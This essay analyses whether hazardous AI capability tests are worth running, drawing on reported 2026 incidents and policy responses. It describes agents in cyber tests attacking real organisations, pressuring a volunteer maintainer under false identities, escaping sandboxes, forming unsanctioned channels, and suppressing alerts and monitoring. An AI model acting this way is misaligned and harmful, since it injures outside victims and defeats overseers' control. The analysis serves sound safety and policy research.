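AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges in two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it and the models needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

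Most of these actions were part of one long effort by a single agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent used false identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that some actions had limited effects and that several nearly succeeded.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in. It continued for three days because nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff looked into it within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models, and conceded that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

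### Why did the accidents happen?

The testers had reduced the models' safeguards in all these cases, and this clearly mattered. When OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym conditions with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But a tester can't restore all of these protections without defeating the purpose of the test.

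Other safeguards would have interfered less. None of Anthropic's instructions specified which systems were off limits, and AISI did not tell its models to avoid real people. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three steps earlier. Such instructions help, but developers shouldn't rely on them to contain a model.

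Containment failed in different ways. Irregular's environments had a connection that was accidentally left open, and Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened without it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lay in the supply chain for tests rather than in four independent model failures. This is persuasive with regard to the open connection. When several developers buy tests from one contractor, one mistake can affect them all, and their separate reports provide less evidence than they seem to.

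In OpenAI's accident, the models broke through a barrier the company had built, whereas AISI had no such barrier. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets with internet access open and the filters off.

Impossible tasks were a factor in several of these tests. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unsanctioned channel. (OpenAI's accounts of the accident count 898 tasks in all, rather than the 869 given earlier.) In some of AISI's runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the test. Two of Anthropic's models looked for targets on the internet after they had trouble reaching the fictional ones. Agents with more computing power also had more time to look for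 a way out. At OpenAI, the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the unsanctioned channel. This is a problem for testers, who need hard tasks and long attempts.

Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures, in which the models took real systems for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. During its incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as coming from the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79 per cent of it to be real. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

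In a further experiment, Anthropic added signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that they were real but carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in about a fifth of the replays. The replays are artificial, and Anthropic used other AI models to grade many of them, but they are evidence against the idea that a better-informed model would have stopped. In the original incidents, Opus 4.7 carried on even after it recognised that its target was a real company.

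Detection was slow nearly everywhere. OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents were doing, and AISI took 3. Anthropic learned in July of break-ins going back to April, and in August of the one from January. Earlier detection would not have prevented the first unsanctioned action, but it could have prevented much of what followed, particularly at OpenAI. The decision there on 27 June let a run continue after staff had already linked it to suspicious activity.

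### How often do tests cause accidents?

The published counts give wildly different rates:

| What was counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI's test, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
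| Anthropic's wider scan | 7 of about 481 million | 0.0000015% |

AISI's 8 per cent rate comes from a test with open internet access, so it can't be applied to a sealed test. The ten incidents behind it were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, which made further incidents more likely. The rate also depends heavily on the model.

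Anthropic's first rate is nearly 3,000 times the second, although both describe almost the same incidents. The second is so low mainly because the scan included a vast number of records unrelated to cyber tests. The first is more useful, but it still combines different models and environments. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, with mixed signs of realism and no solution within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

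A developer deciding whether to test needs to know the chance of an accident across the whole test (*h* in the previous section), which can consist of thousands of runs. Anthropic's first review found three separate incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in would be 2 per cent in a test of 1,000 runs and 19 per cent in a test of 10,000. In the invented example, testing was worthwhile as long as the chance of an accident stayed below 6.2 per cent, a limit that a test would reach at about 3,000 runs. The real limit may be higher, because the example assumed that an accident does as much damage as releasing a dangerous model, and the break-ins so far seem to have done much less. But it could be lower, because newer models are more capable than those that produced most of the data.

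The best-documented accident in a properly sealed test is OpenAI's. It shows that the risk is real, but we can't estimate how often such accidents happen without knowing how many comparable tests ended without one.

The counts also leave out incidents that nobody has found or reported. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. He alleges that the company told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are losses of control reported by OpenAI itself, not confirmed attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

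California has sued OpenAI, claiming that its testing is a public nuisance and that the company misled the public about its safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In October, it had said that it had notified the affected organisations. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

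Incidents at other companies may also be missing. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR had already documented dozens more across the major developers and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. But METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. Evaluators who find nothing should publish that too, along with the number of runs they checked, because a rate based only on organisations that had accidents will be too high.

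Some incidents happened during training or everyday use, not in tests. OpenAI's agents first set up an unsanctioned channel in May, during training. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in another training run allegedly left its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run went on for another two hours. Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Holding back from a capability test would not have prevented any of these incidents. A developer should therefore count only the risk that a test adds to the risk of training and using the model. For a cyber test, that added risk could still be large, because the tester reduces the safeguards and tells the model to attack something.

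### Was the harm worth it?

The known victims were outsiders who had no say in whether the tests went ahead. They suffered break-ins, stolen credentials, copied data and some deleted records, and had to spend time investigating and making repairs. None of the accounts describes injuries or physical damage.

Developers learned important things. OpenAI found that its models could break into a real company's systems without seeing their source code, which its scores on artificial tasks had not established. Anthropic learned that its pre-release checks had failed to reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave, and added new ones. Software makers learned of flaws that criminals might otherwise have found first. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its records, without which the victims might never have known they were affected.

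But almost all of this came from the accidents, not from the results the tests were supposed to produce. In AISI's incident, AISI had no control over what its agents did on the open internet for three days, and a volunteer, not AISI, stopped the worst of it. AISI is therefore too generous when it presents the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, in a controlled evaluation.

A stronger defence is that nobody could have learned the same things safely. Anthropic's simulated version reproduced the behaviour, but only after the company knew what to look for. In that simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they knew the target was real.

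Even so, most of the harm was not necessary to get the information. Irregular and its clients could have checked the connections before they started, AISI could have watched its runs as they happened, and OpenAI could have stopped in June. These precautions would have been a small burden compared with the value of the tests. California argues in its suit that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. That may well be true of these tests as the companies ran them, but the same tests might have been worth running with better containment. The attack that began in OpenAI's sandbox is the hardest to call avoidable, because the models used flaws that nobody knew about, and ordinary care might not have prevented it.

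All these accidents happened in cyber tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often biological or chemical tests cause accidents. In a cyber test, the model has tools to act on computer systems, and an accident leaves traces that investigators can follow. In many biological and chemical tests, the model only gives written answers. If someone stole the model or misused an answer, the harm might appear long after the test, and investigators might never trace it back. The reports on the 2026 accidents don't show such harm, but they give no reason to rule it out.

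## What can a developer do instead of running a hazardous test?

A developer that skips a hazardous test still has to decide how to handle the model. It can add the strict safeguards it would use if the test had found the danger, look for a safer test, or wait until it can run the original test more safely. Sometimes none of these options is good enough, and the developer has reason to run the hazardous test with more care.

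### Assume the worst

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, though the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI made the same choice about the cyberattack capability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Automated monitors watched for suspicious activity and passed high-risk requests to a weaker model.

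Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. These make it harder to steal the model or to use it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but could no longer rule out the danger as clearly as it had for earlier models.

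Both companies still tested these models, and the results were worrying enough to make them unsure whether the models were dangerous. They skipped only the last step of proving the danger. A precautionary rating is most useful where, as in biology, a safe test can raise suspicion but only a hazardous or unethical one could confirm it.

Whether it makes sense to add safeguards without first proving the danger depends on how much they burden the developer and ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the filters that Anthropic uses against weapons requests. The filters needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. Those burdens are small compared with the benefit of protection against a biological attack, so proving the danger first would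 have had little value.

The precautions for Astra were much more burdensome. From August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on the model because it *might* have reached the Critical level. The company estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models. Many training runs and tests also had to wait while staff moved them to more secure systems. When precautions are this burdensome, a developer has a stronger reason to find out whether it needs them.

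A developer that assumes the worst and treats a model as having reached one threshold must still decide whether it has reached the next. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the Level 3 protections without proof that it needed them, but relied on tests to conclude that it didn't need Level 4. A developer that skips the test also loses its other benefits, such as learning which protections to build and helping governments prepare.

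With Astra, OpenAI took the precautions first and confirmed the Critical rating about three weeks later. This order makes sense even for a developer that intends to test, because the precautions also make the test less risky.

### Use a substitute test

A substitute test is a safer test whose result is used in place of a hazardous test's result. Testers have used substitute tests for self-replication since at least early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested GPT-4 before its release. ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

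ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a system, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) lists some of the smaller tasks that ARC tried, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server. Another was hiring a worker on TaskRabbit, which led to the deceptive messages mentioned earlier. ARC concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating by itself, but ARC had not given the model extra training for the task or tested the final version.

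Some readers of the forum LessWrong worried that the trial was dangerous. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied that the trial was much less likely to cause a disaster than the planned release of the model. He thought that underestimating models was then a greater danger than accidents during tests. But he accepted that testers would need to handle the risk more carefully with more intelligent models, or if they started to train models for the dangerous task. His judgement was reasonable for GPT-4, which was bad at most of what ARC asked it to do, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that can break into real companies.

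AISI later extended this idea in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), which divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups to test these parts without asking any model to replicate in the wild. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, or in 9 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent servers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from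 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

Scores on the parts of a task don't translate neatly into a score for the whole. If a model succeeds at each of four stages 80 per cent of the time, and the stages are independent, it will get through all four only 41 per cent of the time. But a model that fails at one part may find a way round it. To publish its malicious software package in the incident described earlier, Mythos 5 needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. According to Anthropic, the model couldn't find a free number or get the money to pay for one, so it found another email provider and carried on. Mythos 5 would have failed a separate test of whether it could obtain a phone number, and that result would have wrongly suggested that the model was stuck.

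**Harmless materials.** In biology, testers can have people practise the techniques that a weapon would require without making anything dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a human uplift trial that did this with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. About half, chosen at random, had help from AI models, while the others had only the internet.

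Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the others succeeded. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

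The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer. Models that did very well on written exams about laboratory work were of modest help to the people doing that work in the trial, so a developer that relied only on exams could have greatly overestimated the danger.

But the trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6 to at least about 22 per cent. It would probably have missed a doubling, which would be serious if thousands of people might attempt such a thing. The result also doesn't cover later models or trained biologists, who could benefit from different kinds of help. Laboratory trials are slow, and by the time Hong and colleagues published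 theirs, developers had replaced the models in it.

**Simulated targets.** AISI's simulated company networks let a model attempt a whole cyberattack without a real victim, as long as the network is sealed. A simulation becomes less informative once several models can complete it, because it can't show which of them is the most dangerous. Models are starting to reach that point. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks.

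Anthropic has simulated the tools as well. To study what happens when training rewards cheating, it trained a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating, then put it into scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), another language model made up the response to every action, so no action could affect a real computer. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic ran the same scenarios on several of its released models, and none behaved as badly.

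This method works well for finding out what a model is *willing* to do, but much less well for finding out what it is *able* to do, because a language model simulating a server can't reliably predict whether an attack would work on a real one. The model being tested may also suspect that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

**Weaker models.** Shevlane and colleagues' advice to start with smaller models also applies here, although some abilities appear only at larger scale. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and used smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards.

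All of these substitutes can give false reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. The old tests may have measured behavior over short periods well, but OpenAI now needed to measure it over longer ones.

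In the earlier invented example, a developer who trusted a test that misses 80 per cent of dangers would expect a loss of 164, compared with 100 if they added the safeguards without testing. Developers can guard against this by trying a substitute test on a model whose abilities are already known. For example, if Mythos 5 failed to break into a simulated company, the simulation would be a poor guide to other models, because Mythos 5 has broken into a real one.

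### Postpone the test

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July 2026, the day it began searching its records for break-ins. It soon resumed its internal tests. Outside evaluators' tests of unreleased models stayed suspended for longer, but had resumed by 31 August.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the halt. It had relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that layer was missing in its own incidents. OpenAI's accident had also shown that a model could escape a sealed environment. Before restarting, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to commit to a verified sandbox, clear limits in the model's instructions and monitoring that can stop a run in progress. It also asked them to confirm that each task has a solution.

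AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident and took about two months to restart most of them. Before restarting them, it tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI paused work on its models twice. After the Hugging Face break-in, it suspended work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. In September, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped training, testing and all other use of its most capable models with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that before ending this second pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it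 had closed the gap, and then attack its own systems to look for others. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked.

A delay is worthwhile if the developer can use it to make the test safer. In the earlier example, the version of the test with a 2 per cent chance of an accident had an expected net gain of 42, so the developer should be willing to wait for it if the loss from the delay is less than 42.

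But the danger may grow during the delay if the developer keeps training the model and using it internally, because the model becomes more capable while the developer knows less and less about it. Postponing a test is much safer if the developer also pauses training. OpenAI's September pause avoided this problem because it covered both training and testing. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and covered only its higher-risk training exercises, so its unreleased models may have kept improving while outside evaluators could not run cyber tests on them.

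Postponement has serious drawbacks. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some of the delayed work was on safety. The company tried to limit the disruption by moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

A pause can also include hazardous tests. OpenAI spent part of the September pause having teams of agents try to escape from its systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used mistakes in OpenAI's configuration and previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. The risk seems justified, since OpenAI knew in advance what it would do with the results and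 repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. Anthropic asks its evaluators to do something similar before a cyber test, but without internet access, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

Each organisation decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* objects that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe. It also criticises Anthropic for not explaining its new safeguards in detail, which is unfair, because Anthropic published a fairly full list. The first objection is stronger. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes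 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. These findings are a good reason for someone outside the company to check whether OpenAI restarted too soon, though they don't prove that it did.

All these pauses also came after an accident or an escape. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is true only if the safeguards work as intended, and Anthropic had just discovered that some had not worked. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler says the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".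 For a hazardous test, this would mean deciding beforehand which warning signs will stop it.

### Test anyway, with more care

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI deliberately tried to make gpt-oss dangerous by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cyberattack, OpenAI trained it on exercises in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of information.

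Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below High in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other models that people could already download, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI released the original models partly because of these results.

This is close to the kind of work that Shevlane and colleagues compared to gain-of-function research, and for a few weeks or months OpenAI held models it had trained to help with attacks. But the alternatives were poor. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so testing the ordinary version would have measured a protection that attackers could remove. Assuming the worst would have meant not releasing the models, because a developer can't recall copies that other people already have or add safeguards to them. Tests are most useful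 when they could change a large and irreversible decision, and this one therefore had a real chance of doing so.

Like other capability tests, the study gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Its conclusion also depends on o3 being below High. If OpenAI's tests had underestimated o3, the comparison with o3 would make gpt-oss seem safer than it is. By publishing the method, OpenAI helped other developers test their models but also gave some guidance to people who might want to misuse one.

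### Do cyber tests need the internet?

The main dispute about hazardous tests since the accidents of 2026 has been over internet access. Security companies have isolated dangerous software from the internet for a generation, but Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues that some AI models may need controlled internet access. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he says testers must get as close as possible to the threat they want to measure. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that AISI has made a similar argument. The Hugging Face break-in also supports Lahav to some extent, because OpenAI learned something about its models from it that it had not learned from its artificial tasks.

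Lahav has a stake in this, since Irregular sells tests and its mistakes led to several of the break-ins. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints from security experts that the company's account of those mistakes left important questions unanswered. In November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, and called the fix very straightforward. If that is right, the tests could have been realistic without the break-ins. Irregular had meant to seal those tests, so their failure is little evidence about whether carefully controlled access can work. AISI's incident is more relevant because AISI opened the connection on purpose, though without live monitoring or clear rules for the agents.

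Much of what the internet provides is available in safer forms. Testers can download tools in advance, install real software on their own machines for the model to attack, and give the model a stored copy of the web. A stored copy still needs strong containment, because OpenAI was using one in the September training run and the agent got out through a gap in the filtering. Real people and other companies' live systems are harder to replace. Volunteers could play a software maintainer whom the model tries to deceive, and a company could agree to let the model attack its systems. These substitutes are imperfect, but the people involved would have consented.

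If testers connect a model to the internet, they have to be able to stop it very quickly. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. That is much faster than 11 days, but it could still take an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was online. For a connected test, a monitor that blocks an action before it happens, as Anthropic's now does, is much more useful than an alert, but it may also block legitimate steps in the test and make the model look weaker than it is.

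Anthropic and AISI now both require testers to justify internet access. Anthropic considers allowing it for unreleased models only when the evaluator and Anthropic can establish that they will reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. AISI used to allow it by default in its simulated networks but says it will now require a reason each time.

A sealed test seems the better choice because its mistakes are easier to correct. It may miss an ability that a connected test would have revealed, but a developer that knows this can treat a clean result with suspicion and keep its safeguards in place. If a model in a connected test breaks into the systems of a company that never agreed to take part, the developer can't undo the break-in. This argument depends on the developer distrusting a clean result, which is hard to do when that result also allows it to release a product.

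## Does it matter that someone else may run the test anyway?

According to the replacement argument, holding back achieves nothing because someone else will do the same thing anyway. The forum commenter thought that testing dangerous AI does more harm than good, except when someone else is about to do something even more dangerous. That exception could cover nearly every test, because a developer can almost always name a rival that might run the same one.

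A careful defender of the argument would say that several developers have models of similar strength, and that at least one of them will run the hazardous test whatever the others do. An accident does the same damage whoever causes it, so on this view a developer that holds back protects nobody. It also loses a result it could have used to design safeguards and, if it is more careful than its rivals, leaves the test to people who are more likely to cause an accident.

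The assumption about rivals is often realistic. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals, unlike scientific ones, rarely hold back. Its example is Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. But holding back can still reduce the risk even if a rival is certain to test, because the developer's own test would usually take place as well as the rival's and add a second chance of an accident.

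### Four cases

In the earlier example, a test had a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do damage of 1,000. The expected damage was 100 and the test's result was worth 62, so the expected net loss was 38. Suppose a rival is now planning the same kind of test with less care, and has a 15 per cent chance of an equally damaging accident. The expected damage from the rival's test is 150.

| What the rival does | Value of the developer's result | Accident loss the developer adds | Accident loss avoided at the rival | Net |
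|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests anyway and keeps its result | 62 | 100 | 0 | −38 |
| Tests anyway and shares its result | 0 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Drops its test because the developer shares a result | 62 | 100 | 150 | +112 |
| Tests anyway and keeps its result, but an accident can happen only once | 62 | 85 | 0 | −23 |

If the rival tests anyway and keeps its result, the developer's choice doesn't change, because the rival's 150 is lost whether or not the developer tests.

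If the rival shares a result that also holds for the developer's model, the developer learns nothing from running its own test and only adds risk. The rival's test is then a reason to hold back, which is the opposite of the replacement argument's conclusion. In practice, one model's result is only partial evidence about another. In AISI's incident, for example, nearly all the unauthorised actions came from one of the seven models. A second test might also catch a danger that the first one missed. But if the two tests miss dangers independently of each other, the second is worth only about 16, far less than the 100 it risks.

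A rival's result might instead make the developer more or less worried about its own model, but this can't make the test worthwhile either. With these costs, the test result is worth at most 81, when the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of danger, and the expected accident loss is still 100. The test could be worthwhile only if it affected what the rival does.

The third case has such an effect, because the developer tests first and shares the result, and the rival then cancels its own, riskier test. This avoids an expected loss of 150, so the developer's test has a net gain of 112. This is the only case in the table where the replacement argument works, and it works only if the rival is willing to cancel a test it intended to run. If the rival does so with probability *q*, the net value is −38 + 150*q*, which is positive only when *q* is above about 25 per cent.

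To estimate *q*, a developer can ask whether the result will arrive before the rival starts testing, whether the two models are similar enough for one result to apply to both, and whether the rival wants to know if its model is dangerous or wants a score to advertise. The rival also has to trust the developer's work, which is difficult if the developer withholds the method for fear of helping criminals.

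Events in the summer of 2026 give a little evidence about how testers react to each other. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests two days after OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in. AISI did not stop its tests, and its agents began their unauthorised actions two days after that. News of an accident is more alarming than an ordinary test result, yet only one of these two testers stopped. A developer that expects its result to stop a rival from running a test should be able to explain why that rival would behave like Anthropic.

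The developer should also ask whether a safer test would persuade the rival. The harmless test described earlier, which finds 80 per cent of dangers, was worth 44. If it also made the rival cancel, the net gain would be 194. The hazardous test is the better choice only if it is about 55 percentage points more likely to make the rival cancel, which is a lot to expect from a slightly more sensitive test.

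### Accidents that can happen only once

So far, two accidents have done twice as much damage as one, but some harms don't add up this way. If a model escaped and copied itself so widely that nobody could remove it, a second escape of a similar model might add little. Similarly, publishing a recipe for a weapon a second time can't make it much more public.

In such cases, the developer's accident matters only if the rival doesn't have one. The rival avoids an accident 85 per cent of the time, so the developer's test adds an expected loss of 85 rather than 100, and the net loss falls from 38 to 23. The test is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident elsewhere is above 38 per cent. With one rival, that chance is only 15 per cent. With three such rivals whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one has an accident is just under 39 per cent, and the developer's test has a tiny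 net gain.

This version of the replacement argument is the hardest to answer, because it works even if the developer has no influence over anyone. But it requires an accident that is very likely to happen anyway and can't get much worse. Each accident in 2026 had its own victims, and none of them was better off because someone else had already been attacked, so the argument doesn't fit those accidents.

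### A rival about to release an untested model

The forum commenter's exception is more plausible if the rival is planning a release. But comparing a hazardous test with the release of a dangerous model to millions of people is misleading unless the test can affect the release, because the test may look harmless by comparison.

Suppose the developer's and the rival's models either share a dangerous capability or are both harmless, and the rival plans to release its model without extra safeguards. If the developer's test finds the danger and the rival then adds safeguards, the rival avoids a loss of 1,000 at a cost of 100. The test finds a danger 18 per cent of the time, so the expected benefit is 162, which turns the test's net loss of 38 into a net gain of 124. The rival has to heed the warning at least 23 per cent of the time for the test to be worthwhile.

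If the rival would release its model whatever the test found, its recklessness is no reason to test and may even be a reason not to. Criminals who can use the rival's unprotected model have less need of the developer's model, so the developer's safeguards prevent less harm. If the safeguards prevent a loss of less than 100, they are no longer worth adding, whatever the test finds. The test then has no benefit and a net loss of 100. A developer can't consistently argue that its rivals make its safeguards pointless and that it must run a dangerous test to find out whether it needs them.

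An important exception is when the result may help someone defend against the rival's model, for example by showing software makers which flaws to fix before the model's release.

The replacement argument is also less relevant when the developer makes the irreversible decision, such as releasing a model's weights. Someone else will almost certainly run the test after the release, but that is too late to inform the decision. OpenAI's hazardous training of gpt-oss was still useful because OpenAI did it while it could decide not to release the model.

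### What developers' policies say about rivals

Developers have written versions of the replacement argument into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February and has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that he didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

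Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives the reasoning in more detail. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

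The appendix contains three conditional commitments. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
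- If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it needs to.
- If a competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, or where Anthropic can't tell. The replacement argument is about this situation, which is also the most likely one. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario it is in.

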